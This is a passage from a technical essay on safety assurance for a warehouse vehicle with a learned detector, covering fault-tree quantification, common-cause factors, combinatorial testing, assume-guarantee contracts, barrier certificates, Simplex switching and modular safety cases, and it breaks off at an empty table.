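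Epstein and Rauzy built diagrams for all 181 accident sequences of a large nuclear model, after rewriting its formulas to make them easier to handle. They then compared the usual cut-set results with exact ones and found the cut-set results wrong in a significant proportion of cases. They warn against drawing definitive conclusions from one model, but their results show that the errors in the usual method do not reliably cancel. Summing raises the estimate, cut-offs lower it, and the usual treatment of barriers that *work* along a path adds further approximations.

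Commercial software often combines exact and approximate calculation. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) describe such a method in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*. The method is part of RiskSpectrum, a program sold by their employer. The program builds a diagram from the most important cut sets and applies the min-cut upper bound to the rest. If the diagram exceeds its memory limit, the program moves more sets to the approximate part. Because it starts from a list of cut sets, it cannot restore a set that an earlier cut-off removed.

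A program can also extract minimal cut sets from a finished diagram. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) describes an algorithm for this, but it works only if a further failure never makes an unsafe system safe. When one barrier can cancel another, an accident may depend on a component working, so the analyst has to keep conditions such as "the detector works" alongside the failures.

None of these techniques can find a cause that the analyst left out of the tree. If the tree omitted the power unit, even an exact calculation for the warehouse vehicle would give one accident in a million demands.

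### Common-cause groups and alpha factors

An engineer can draw the power unit in the fault tree, but many shared causes, such as dirt, a bad batch of parts or a careless repair, are too numerous or too vague to draw one by one. Nuclear analysts therefore put similar components into a common-cause group. For each combination of components in the group, they add one event to the tree to represent any cause that disables exactly that combination. A group of m components has 2ᵐ − 1 such events. A group of four pumps has 15: four that disable a single pump, six that disable two, four that disable three and one that disables all four.

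Hardly any plant has the data to estimate 15 probabilities separately. The basic parameter model needs only four, because it treats the pumps as interchangeable. The alpha factor model takes these numbers from counts of past failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the formula. If nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k components of the group failed from a shared cause (or one component failed alone, for k = 1), then

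αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

Suppose the records for groups of four pumps contain 200 failure events. One pump failed in 190 of them, two in 7, three in 2, and all four in 1. The alpha factors are these counts as fractions of the total: 0.95, 0.035, 0.01 and 0.005. An average event disables 1.07 pumps. If each pump fails on 1 demand in 100, the four pumps together average 0.04 failures per demand, or about 0.04/1.07 = 0.037 events. The probability that a single event disables all four pumps on a given demand is therefore 0.037 × 0.005, or about 0.00019. Multiplying the four pumps' failure probabilities gives 0.00000001.

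The beta factor doesn't account for events that disabled two or three pumps. These matter if the plant needs two working pumps, because losing three is then enough to cause an accident. Events that disable three or four pumps have a combined probability of about 0.00056, three times the probability of losing all four. But this estimate is based on three events out of 200, so one more or one fewer would change it by a third.

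Ma and colleagues report how much the factors vary with the cause of failure and the type of component. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the general value of α₂ in a group of two is 0.0107, so about 1 failure event in 93 disables both pumps. For failures with an environmental cause, the value is 0.0347, or about 1 in 29. Strainers, which filter debris out of water, have starting estimates two to three times as high as the general ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent lower. Using one set of factors for everything will therefore overstate the danger for some equipment and understate it for other equipment. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory plan to use separate estimates for each type of component in their next update.

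New data are also becoming scarcer. The NRC's database recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Events that disabled a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make the estimates increasingly difficult, and think a new method may be necessary.

Analysts can save further effort by screening out groups that don't need to be modelled. A common method is to assume strong dependence in every group at first. If a group still contributes almost nothing to the accident probability, the analyst can set it aside and use the available data to model the others. This is safer than applying a cut-off to values that assume independence, because the screening value is deliberately too high.

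Analysts also have to decide which components belong in the same group. Under the NRC's guidance, redundant components generally share a group if they use the same failure data, even when their manufacturers differ. A reserve generator with its own data stays out of the main emergency generators' group. The NRC concedes that this can understate the risk, since the same people may maintain both kinds in the same surroundings. One plant's emergency feedwater system had motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps with some parts in common, and in 1998 the packing that seals the pumps failed in both types. The NRC still advises against modelling such similarities explicitly, because so few events are on record that the estimate would add more uncertainty than insight. It wants analysts to consider the omission as an uncertainty in their results.

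The method suits components with many identical units and a long operating history. The warehouse vehicle's learned detector has no comparable record. For software, Ma and colleagues distinguish two cases. Redundant copies of a program may fail together, which resembles a common-cause failure among pumps. One control system may also disable many different machines, and that dependence belongs in the fault tree as an explicit event, like the failure of the vehicle's power unit.

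### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing needs no failure probabilities. The tester lists the factors that might matter, such as whether each barrier is on or off, and gives each factor a small number of settings. A program then produces a covering array, a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. In a covering array of strength t, every combination of settings for any t factors appears in at least one row. Testing at strength 2 is called pairwise testing.

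Six tests are enough for every pair among ten barriers, each of which can be on or off:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| B | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| C | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| D | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
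| E | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| F | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

Test A has every barrier off, so it covers "off, off" for all 45 pairs. Each barrier is on in three of the other five tests, and no two barriers are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five share at least one test, so every pair of barriers is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each barrier in a pair is also on in at least one test where the other is off. Testing every combination of the ten barriers would take 1,024 tests instead of six.

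The saving grows with the size of the system. In an example from the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing*, 20 factors with five settings each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests cover all pairs. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops a widely used program for generating such arrays, the number of tests at strength t is proportional to vᵗ log n for n factors with v settings each. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as factors are added, but with five settings, raising the strength by one multiplies it by about five.

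Some combinations cannot occur, and the program has to leave them out. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid. On the vehicle, the supervisor's video cannot be on while the radio link is off.

### How many factors real failures involve

Pairwise testing is of little use if most failures need four or five conditions at once. Between 1999 and 2004, NIST examined records of software failures, including 15 years of medical device recalls, to find out how many conditions failures required. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) quotes one failure from this work that occurred only when a device's altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who varied one setting at a time could have missed it.

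NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures involved one or two factors, and progressively fewer involved three or more. NIST has seen no failure that involved more than six. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, lists six studies in which the largest number of factors involved in a failure ranged from four to six, and calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST concludes that covering all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive", though this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

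Testing only pairs of factors is popular, but it can miss many faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing* cites investigations in which pairwise tests could identify between 50 and 97 per cent of faults. The share also depends on the software's age. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, explains in a tutorial that testing and use first remove the easy faults, which involve one or two factors. The faults that remain in a mature program are more likely to involve three or more.

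The six tests above also cover some larger combinations by chance. Ten barriers form 120 groups of three, and at least one test turns on all three barriers in 90 of them. No test does so for the other 30, such as barriers 1, 9 and 10. The tests would miss the hazard from the warehouse's list of fixtures, which needs three changes at once, if those changes were in those columns. Twelve well-chosen tests would cover every combination of settings for every group of three.

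The NIST figures may not carry over to learned components. SBA Research compares the failure data with 7,685 conditions in avionics software, the "if" and "while" statements that decide what a program does next. The number of variables per condition is distributed similarly to the number of factors per failure. This makes sense for code that people write, since few programmers write a condition with eight variables. A learned detector has no such conditions for fog, posture or reflective clothing, so testers would have to measure how many such factors must combine to make it fail.

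### Covering arrays for AI models

Researchers have nevertheless applied combinatorial testing to AI. *TestifAI* (2026) describes its use on altered inputs, where the tester changes an image in several ways, each at several strengths, and covers every pair of changes. According to the paper, such tests aim at coverage and do not predict how the changes interact in the model. Other researchers have tried to cover combinations of activity inside a model. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), describes DeepCT, a tool that generates inputs until it has covered the chosen combinations of neurons, the model's small computing units. According to the survey, this can require a great deal of computation for large models.

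*M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer written questions about images, cites evidence that covering more neurons does not necessarily find more defects. It therefore judges a test set by the failures the set exposes. It also compares a reduced set with a complete one to see which failures remain among the cases that the reduced set passed.

*M³-Test* also points out that the tester's choice of factors determines what the array guarantees. Suppose there are four kinds of change to an image and four to a question, each at three strengths. If "image version" and "question version" are two factors with 12 settings each, covering every pair means running all 144 combinations. If kind and strength are separate factors, 16 tests cover every pair. Both plans are pairwise, but the smaller one leaves at least 128 of the 144 combinations of image version and question version untested.

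### Why the tests do not bound rare probabilities

A covering array can reveal that two barriers interfere with each other, but it does not measure how often people will get hurt. Each combination may occur in only one test, and if a dangerous combination leads to a collision only once in a thousand times, that test will almost certainly pass. The array also tests rare settings far more often than they occur in the warehouse, so the share of failed tests is not an accident rate. Showing that accidents happen in fewer than one in a million demands still takes millions of accident-free demands, drawn from the conditions in which the vehicle will work.

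Unlike ordinary software settings, barriers can hide interference between other barriers. In every test except A, six barriers are on, and any of them may stop the vehicle. If two interfere with each other, another may still prevent a collision, so the testers have to check what each barrier did as well as whether the dummy was hit.

LogiGear Magazine mentions two more limits. Testers have to reduce continuous quantities to a few values, so a vehicle tested with loads of 100 and 500 kilograms may still behave badly at 300. They also need to know the correct result for each test.

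### What each method assumes about the cases it skips

A cut-off assumes that the discarded sets add up to little. The analyst can check this by lowering the cut-off tenfold and seeing how much the total changes, but the check does not help if the sets were small only because someone assumed independence. A common-cause group assumes that its members are alike and share no important cause with components outside it. The analyst can move a doubtful component into the group and see how much the result changes. A covering array assumes that no failure needs more than t factors. If testing in threes finds failures that testing in pairs missed, the analyst has good reason to test in fours. Finding no new failures is encouraging but does not prove that testing in fours would find none.

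Because these assumptions differ, the methods can partly correct one another. When a covering array reveals a conflict between two barriers, engineers can add it to the fault tree and estimate how often it will occur. Testers can also use a list of minimal cut sets to identify larger combinations worth testing separately, even if the array does not contain them.

The list of fixtures shows how much still depends on what the engineers think to include. No part of the vehicle fails in that case, so a fault tree built from component failures would not contain it. Twelve tests that cover every combination of settings for any three factors would include the dangerous combination only if someone had listed the three changes as factors. The test would also need a dummy standing still in the aisle for more than a minute.

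## Proving each part separately with contracts

A proof about a model of the warehouse vehicle can cover every run, whereas a test of the vehicle covers only one. But proving something about a whole system usually means dealing with all the combined states of its parts. Engineers can avoid much of this work by proving properties of each part separately. Since no part works alone, each proof needs a contract, which states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds.

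### The assume-guarantee rule

Computer scientists write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the claim that part M guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. If the part needs no assumption, they write "true" in place of A. The basic rule for combining two parts, M₁ and M₂, has two premises:

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

The symbol ∥ means that the parts run together. The rule works because the second premise ensures that M₂ satisfies A whatever its surroundings do. M₁'s surroundings therefore satisfy A on every run of the combined system, so by the first premise M₁ guarantees G on every run.

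If each part has 1,000 states, the combined system may have a million, but each premise involves only one part and the assumption A. This reduces the work only if A is much simpler than M₂. As with any compositional proof, if the model omits a link between the parts, such as a shared battery, the result may be false for the system as built.

### When circular assumptions are sound

In many systems, two parts rely on each other. M₁ guarantees G₁ if M₂ provides G₂, and M₂ guarantees G₂ if M₁ provides G₁. Neither guarantee follows by logic alone, because both claims are also true when both guarantees fail. The circular argument about the detector and the supervisor had this form.

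Such an argument can be sound if each guarantee reaches slightly further in time than the assumption behind it. Suppose two vehicles share a wide aisle and start in opposite lanes. Each guarantees to keep to its own lane for the next tenth of a second, provided the other has kept to its lane until now. If either vehicle ever left its lane, there would be a first tenth of a second in which that happened. But both would have kept to their lanes until then, so both contracts would still apply and neither vehicle could leave. Both guarantees must hold in the starting state, and the argument then extends them one step at a time.

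It does not work for guarantees that something will *eventually* happen. If two vehicles at a crossing each have a contract that requires them to cross once the other has crossed, both can satisfy their contracts by waiting forever.

Continuous time has no "next step", so the argument needs more care. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023), in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, use contracts under which, for every time t, if a part's inputs have stayed within the assumed range up to t, its state and outputs have stayed within the guaranteed range up to t. These contracts can be combined, even when the parts form a loop, if every part's guaranteed outputs lie within the range that the receiving parts assume. This result comes from an earlier theorem and requires that a small change in the state change the rates of motion at most in proportion.

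Two quantities x and y show why the condition matters. Both start at zero, x grows at the rate √y, and y grows at the rate √x. Each stays at zero as long as the other does, so both contracts hold. But x = y = t²/4 also satisfies the equations. In that solution, both quantities leave zero at the same instant, so neither breaks its contract first. The condition excludes this case because a square root is infinitely steep at zero.

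### A contract for the scanner

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's scanner detects objects up to 4 metres ahead, the vehicle takes 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the vehicle travels 0.2v metres before it starts braking and another v²/2 metres before it stops.

| Speed (m/s) | Reaction (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) | Stops within 4 m? |
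|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 1.4 | yes |
| 2.6 | 0.52 | 3.38 | 3.9 | yes |
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 4.50 | 5.1 | no |

A test report might state that the scanner stops the vehicle before it reaches an obstacle. The contract has to add the assumption that the vehicle is travelling at no more than 2.6 metres per second when the obstacle comes within range. The vehicle normally travels at 3 metres per second, and only the detector slows it to 1.5. If the detector misses someone, the vehicle still hits the person at about 1.5 metres per second, even though the scanner responds correctly.

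Now suppose the engineers measured the scanner's failure probability of 1 in 1,000 on vehicles that the detector had already slowed. The scanner then provides no protection on the demands the detector misses. The two devices fail together on about 1 demand in 100, which is 1,000 times the product of their failure probabilities.

A separate speed limiter removes this dependence. If it holds the motor to 1.5 metres per second regardless of what the detector does, the basic rule applies, with the scanner and brakes as M₁, the limiter as M₂ and "speed at most 1.5" as A. The vehicle then takes twice as long over every trip, unless the limiter acts only in aisles where people walk. A scanner with a range of more than 5.1 metres would also remove the dependence, without slowing the vehicle.

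The calculation also treats the obstacle as stationary. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.4 metres while it stops from 1.5 metres per second, which brings the total to 3.8 metres and leaves very little margin. From 2.6 metres per second, the total would be 7.8 metres, so that limit is enough for pillars but not for people. The contract also has to exclude anyone who steps out closer than the stopping distance, and another barrier has to deal with that case.

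The assumption about the brakes has a larger margin. At 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle facing a stationary obstacle could brake at less than a third of the assumed rate and still stop within 4 metres. Safety engineers also use contracts to connect separate parts of a written safety argument.

For systems with many parts, Tan and colleagues automate the search for compatible contracts. For each part, a program computes the widest range of inputs it can certify as safe. It also computes the narrowest range it can certify for the part's own state, so that the part disturbs its neighbours as little as possible. Neighbouring parts then adjust their contracts, without a central calculation, until each part's guarantees satisfy its neighbours' assumptions. Tan and colleagues prove that the search ends and finds a solution if one exists, but only for systems that have no loops in their connections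 or whose parts are all alike, and only under further technical conditions. They tried the method on a line of vehicles following one another and on the temperatures of connected rooms.

### Railway interlockings in standard pieces

Railway engineers have taken this way of dividing work further than most. An interlocking system controls points and signals so that trains do not collide or derail. Engineers can verify one with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, but for a large network this may take too long or exceed the computer's memory. *Automated Compositional Verification of Interlocking Systems* (Haxthausen, Fantechi and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method that divides the track into small standard pieces.

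A program cuts the network between two neighbouring sections of track. On each side of the cut it adds a border section, with a signal for trains coming in and another for trains going out, unless signals are already there. Each piece then has the form of a small complete network, and its border represents traffic from everywhere else. In *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems*, Haxthausen and Fantechi (2023) proved that if the pieces are safe, the whole network is safe, provided the cut meets certain conditions, such as dividing the network into exactly two parts and crossing no route more than once. The converse also holds, so an unsafe piece means an unsafe network.

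The program can keep cutting until every piece is either a plain stretch of track or a single set of points with plain track on its three sides. Haxthausen and colleagues checked both kinds of piece once, with every permitted arrangement of signals, in less than three seconds. An earlier result allows any amount of extra plain track at certain places in a piece. A new network that divides completely into these pieces needs no further model checking.

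| Network | Sets of points | Routes | Pieces | Time to check the whole network | Time to divide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish line with eight stations | 39 | 179 | 68 | 6.4 hours | 1.5 seconds |
| Binche station, Belgium | 4 | 18 | 4 | 91 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Piéton station, Belgium | 12 | 48 | 13 | 13.8 hours | 0.5 seconds |
| Tramway line | 12 | 62 | 12 | 12.0 hours | 0.5 seconds |
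| Flying junction | 16 | 40 | 16 | 17.3 hours | 0.7 seconds |

All five networks divided completely. The time needed to check a whole network depends on more than its size. The Danish line has more than twice as many sets of points as the flying junction but took about a third as long to check.

The comparison leaves out the researchers' one-time work on the theorem. It also relies on the division program being correct. Haxthausen and colleagues wrote two versions of the program, which agreed in every test, but they had not proved the algorithm correct. An error in the algorithm could lead to a valid proof about the wrong network. They also conjecture that every network without loops or flank protection divides completely.

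Flank protection is a safety barrier that sets points and signals outside a train's route so that another train running past a stop signal cannot enter the route from the side. It makes the railway safer but harder to verify, because it links sections of track that would otherwise be separate. When engineers divide the network for verification, they must keep the protecting points in the same piece as the points they protect. Some pieces therefore contain two sets of points, which the library of single-point pieces does not cover. *Formal Verification of Railway Interlockings* (2025) proposes a library of typical sub-networks that engineers verify in advance and reuse. Including linked points in such a library might avoid some of the extra verification work.

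### Barrier certificates

A model checker can list the states of a set of points, but nobody can list every possible speed and position of a vehicle. A barrier certificate covers all of them with one function, B, which assigns a number to each state. Despite its name, it is a proof device and not a safety barrier. It must meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or less in every state in which the system may start.
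2. B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
3. B never increases as the system moves.

A system that starts at or below zero, and whose B never increases, can never reach an unsafe state.

While the vehicle brakes, its speed v falls by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. Let d be its distance to a stationary obstacle. The function B = v²/2 − d is then the distance the vehicle needs to stop minus the distance it has. Both v²/2 and d fall at the rate v, so B stays constant. In a collision, d is zero while v is still positive, so B is positive.

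At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle starts braking with 3.7 metres left. B is then 1.1 − 3.7 = −2.6, so a collision is impossible. At 3 metres per second, it starts braking with 3.4 metres left, and B is 4.5 − 3.4 = 1.1. The first condition fails, and in this case the vehicle hits the obstacle.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005) showed that, in a quite general setting, every safe system has a barrier certificate, but finding one can be hard. Programs commonly search among polynomials, and the number of coefficients to choose grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has up to 15 coefficients in two variables, 35 in three and 330 in seven.

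Sloth (2012), in *Formal Verification of Continuous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes joint work with George Pappas and Rafael Wisniewski, splits the search among the parts of a system. Each part i gets a function Bᵢ of its own state, and the certificate for the whole system is the sum of these functions. For each part,

- Bᵢ ≤ −αᵢ in the part's starting states,
- Bᵢ > βᵢ in its unsafe states,
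- Bᵢ increases no faster than γᵢ.

The αᵢ must add up to at least zero, as must the βᵢ, and the γᵢ must add up to at most zero. Each γᵢ may depend only on the signals that enter and leave part i, so it works like a contract. One part's function may rise if the others together fall at least as fast.

In an example from the thesis, two unconnected quantities, x and y, each shrink at a rate equal to their current value. Both start between 4 and 5. The unsafe states are those in which x has fallen to between 1 and 2 while y is still between 4 and 5. Neither quantity can be proved safe alone, because x is certain to pass through its unsafe range and y starts in its own. But the ratio y/x never changes and starts at 1.25 or less, so the system cannot reach the unsafe states, where the ratio is at least 2.

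Setting B₁ = −ln x and B₂ = ln y − ln 1.5 turns this into a certificate. B₁ rises at rate 1 and B₂ falls at rate 1, so their sum is constant. These logarithms meet all three conditions, but Sloth's own polynomial for this example violates the third because it rises when x is 3.

Sloth's method finds the functions by setting a penalty for violating each shared condition. A program works on each part separately using the current penalties, raises the penalty for any shared condition that the parts together violate, and repeats.

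Sloth applied the method to the emergency shutdown of a wind turbine, treating the aerodynamics, the tower and the drive train as three parts. During shutdown, the blades turn to 90 degrees and the generator slows the rotor to below 0.77 radians per second. The danger is that the tower sways too far or the shaft twists too much. The simplified model has seven variables. A search for a single certificate for the whole turbine failed, while the compositional search reported success.

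The published result does not settle whether the turbine is safe. Sloth counts a state as unsafe only if all three parts are in their unsafe ranges at once. To show that the tower alone never sways too far, an engineer would need another calculation that allows the other two parts to be in any state. The printed certificate is also far above zero at the stated starting speeds, where it should be zero or less. The calculation may have used rescaled variables, but the thesis contains no mention of this.

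### A safe system that the first method cannot verify

Sloth proves that the compositional method works exactly when some certificate is a sum of separate functions of the parts, and reports that it fails even for some linear systems. A system with two coupled quantities shows how. Suppose x changes at the rate x + 2y and y at the rate −2x − y. Then x² + xy + y² stays constant, so the system travels around an ellipse forever.

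Suppose the system starts at x = 1, y = −1, and the unsafe state is x = 1, y = 1. The function x² + xy + y² − 2 is a certificate for the whole system because it is −1 at the start, 1 in the unsafe state, and constant along every path.

No sum B₁(x) + B₂(y) can do the same. The system keeps returning to where it started, so a function that never increases must be constant around each ellipse. The starting ellipse passes through (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the sum must be zero or less at both points. The unsafe ellipse passes through (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the sum must be positive at both. But adding the values at either pair gives the same total, B₁(1) + B₁(−1) + B₂(1) + B₂(−1), which cannot be both positive and zero or less.

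The missing term is xy, which depends on both parts. Sloth's refined method allows this term by letting each part's function depend on the signals the part receives as well as on its own state. With only two parts that receive each other's full state, this saves no work, because each function may then depend on the whole system's state. The method can still save work in a larger system if each part has few neighbours, but the search has more shared variables to coordinate.

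### When no action satisfies every constraint

The vehicle's certificate assumed that the brakes were already on, but a controller that chooses between actions needs a different condition. Tan and colleagues define a control barrier function, which requires that in every state *some* available action satisfies a safety inequality. If a vehicle has two such functions, for two requirements, each ensures that a suitable action exists, but an action that satisfies one inequality may not satisfy the other.

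Suppose a person steps out 1.5 m ahead of the vehicle while it travels at 1.5 m/s. After the reaction time, 1.2 m remain, and the vehicle must brake at 0.94 m/s² or more to stop in time. But its load of crates topples if it brakes at more than 0.8 m/s², so no braking rate protects both the person and the load. If the vehicle had been travelling at 1.3 m/s, braking at 0.8 m/s² would have been enough. The controller therefore has to avoid states in which its requirements conflict, and proving each requirement separately does not show that it will.

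Checking requirements in pairs is also not enough. Suppose the vehicle needs 80 per cent of its tyres' grip to brake for a person and, at the same time, 80 per cent to steer round a pillar. A tyre that uses 80 per cent of its grip for braking has only about 60 per cent left for steering. Any two of the three constraints (the braking, the steering and the limit on grip) can be met together, but not all three.

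By a theorem of the mathematician Eduard Helly, if a finite set of convex constraints on n actions has no common solution, then some n + 1 or fewer of them already conflict. A constraint is convex if any blend of two permitted actions is also permitted. When convex constraints on braking and steering conflict, the conflict can therefore always be traced to three or fewer of them. A computer can usually find such a conflict quickly in any one state, but the proof has to cover every state the vehicle can reach.

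Designers often rank the requirements and let the controller violate the least important one. The vehicle then drops its crates to avoid hitting the person, which is sensible, but any proof that the load stays in place no longer holds.

### Learned components and derived assumptions

A brake's contract can specify how fast the vehicle must slow, but nobody can write down precisely which camera images contain a person, as the learned detector's contract would require. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses, which they regard as ends of a spectrum. Under the "dependability" perspective, developers assume little or nothing about learned components and rely on guards around them. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, they claim some assurance for the components themselves, based on how they built, analysed, tested or restricted them. Where a guard itself needs machine learning, Bloomfield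 and Rushby propose guarding it with successively simpler systems, ending with a conventional one.

Researchers can also start from the safety of the whole system and work out what the learned component would have to do. An early example involved TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline of a taxiway. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network out of their model and used a program to derive the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that would keep the system safe, meaning the one that rules out no more behaviour than it has to.

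The network's size does not affect this calculation because the model does not include the network. But deriving the assumption does not show that TaxiNet meets it. A monitor can check for forbidden sequences of estimates during taxiing, but it cannot determine whether a plausible estimate is correct without another source for the aircraft's position.

In a related case study the same year, *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network had confused one range of positions with another on a set of test images. With these frequencies in the model, they could calculate the probability of an unsafe run.

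### Handing over to a verified controller

A monitor is useful only if the system can act on its warning. In a Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a switch decides which has control. Designers must prove that the baseline controller keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. If the switch always gives it control before the system leaves that set, the safety proof does not depend on how well the advanced controller works.

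*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2017) uses a barrier certificate to define the set. At regular intervals, the switch measures the current state and calculates which states the advanced controller could reach before the next check. If any might lie outside the certified set, the baseline controller takes over.

On the warehouse vehicle, the baseline controller could simply brake, with the earlier function B = v²/2 − d as its certificate. Suppose the switch decides every tenth of a second, the learned controller can accelerate the vehicle by at most 1 metre per second every second, and the brakes react at once. The vehicle is moving at 1.4 metres per second and is 1.2 metres from an obstacle. It needs 0.98 metres to stop, so it is still safe. But after a tenth of a second of full acceleration, it would be moving at 1.5 metres per second with 1.06 metres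 left, and would need 1.13 metres to stop. The switch must therefore hand over to the baseline controller now, even though the learned controller may have been about to brake.

This caution reduces performance somewhat, because the baseline controller will sometimes stop the vehicle unnecessarily. The 2017 paper presents its method as requiring less computation than existing approaches that explore the system's states, and as potentially less cautious. The paper tests the method on a water-tank pump and a car controller that obeys stop signs, both much simpler than a vehicle moving among people.

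A baseline controller this simple could also serve as the possibly perfect channel in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation. But the switch needs the vehicle's speed and the distance to the obstacle. If it gets the distance from the scanner, a dirty lens can make it fail. If it gets the distance from the learned detector, a single detector error can make both the advanced controller and the switch fail. Some machines also lack a simple action that is always safe. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop the way a warehouse vehicle usually can.

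### Assumptions that hold only statistically

For a learned component, engineers may only be able to show that an assumption usually holds. One method, conformal prediction, uses examples with known answers. Suppose the engineers record the detector's error in estimating the distance to a person in each of 999 images. If the next image comes from the same source, the chance that its error exceeds the largest recorded one is at most 1 in 1,000.

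Research published in 2025 has made such bounds more useful in proofs about whole systems. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by Thomas Waite and colleagues, lets the error bound vary with the system's state, because a single bound wide enough for the worst conditions can make a safe system impossible to verify. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues, builds models that overstate the risk with a probability the engineer can choose, and tests them on automatic braking in a driving simulator.

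If the vehicle is provably safe whenever the detector's error stays within the bound, an accident is no more likely than an error that exceeds the bound. For a single image, the probability of such an error is at most 1 in 1,000. Guaranteeing at most 1 in a million by the same method would take 999,999 images.

A demand usually involves many images. If the vehicle uses 100 of them while approaching a person, the chance that at least one exceeds the bound could be as high as 1 in 10, or it could stay near 1 in 1,000 if the errors all occur on the same approaches. The bound for one image does not show where in this range the chance falls.

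The bound is also an average over all images. If 1 image in 1,000 contains fog, the detector could exceed the bound on every foggy image without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer applies if the warehouse changes its lighting, because new images then come from a different source. A controller's mistakes can change the images too. If an aircraft drifts off the centreline, its camera takes images from angles that may be rare in the test data, and the network's estimates may be worst when accuracy matters most.

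Combining several statistical assumptions is easier than combining redundant barriers. Suppose a proof needs both the detector's distance error and the vehicle's measured speed to be within their bounds, and each assumption fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Then one or both fail on at most 2 demands in 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent.

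## Building a safety case in modules

Formal contracts cover only what engineers can put into a mathematical model. The safety case for the warehouse vehicle also depends on test reports, maintenance records and judgements about how supervisors behave, and several teams will write it. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly applies the idea of a contract to written arguments. Engineers split the safety case into modules and record what each module takes from the others.

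### What a module contains

A module is a piece of the safety argument together with its evidence. Its interface, the part that other teams can see, lists the claims the module supports, the evidence it presents and the context in which the claims hold. The interface also lists any claims that still need support from elsewhere, and any claims, evidence or context that the module borrows. Kelly gives these dependencies the same importance as the modules.

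Two modules fit together if one supports a claim that the other needs and their evidence and context agree. For example, a detector module that assumes daylight cannot support a vehicle module that covers the night shift, even if their claims are worded the same way. When two modules fit, engineers record the match as a contract. They can later rewrite one module or replace its evidence, and the rest of the argument still holds as long as the module still meets the contract.

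Kelly draws these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with symbols for claims, context and evidence. He adds a symbol for a claim that one module uses and another supports. In his example, a system is safe because each of its three functions is safe. This reasoning assumes that the functions are independent, so he includes their independence as a claim with its own module. A team can then be made responsible for this assumption, which might otherwise not have been written down.

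Some industries already divided safety cases this way. British rail regulations from 2000 required separate safety cases from the companies running the track, the trains and the stations, although each company had to make assumptions about the others. The European rail standard that Kelly cites reserves one of the six parts of a safety case for links to other safety cases.

### Modular avionics

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function, such as navigation or engine control, its own computer. Because the computers were physically separate, engineers could justify each function on its own. In integrated modular avionics, many functions share a common set of computers, and engineers can move a function from one processor to another. If ten functions can each run on any of five processors, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, arrangements. Writing a safety case for every arrangement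 would take too much work, and writing one for a single arrangement would mean writing a new case whenever somebody moved a function.

Kelly suggests two ways round this. Engineers can define a "blueprint", a class of permitted arrangements, and argue that every arrangement within it is safe. They can also write a "backplane" argument about the shared equipment, showing that no function can overwrite another's memory and that interference over the shared data lines stays within known limits. Each function's module can then rely on that argument instead of considering every possible neighbour. Because the functions still share a computer, the backplane argument also has to cover what happens if that computer fails.

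Splitting a safety case creates new risks. Two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with a hazard, or a weak module may undermine stronger ones that rely on it. Engineers must also decide where to discuss interactions. If every module covers its own interactions, a reader finds everything about one function in one place, but a single change may require edits to many modules. Kelly considers a separate interaction module harder to follow but easier to maintain.

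### The warehouse vehicle in four modules

Suppose the engineers have added a speed limiter for aisles where people walk, and a motion sensor that brings up the supervisor's picture even if the detector reports nobody. They write one module for each barrier and a fourth for interactions:

| Module | Claim | What the claim relies on |
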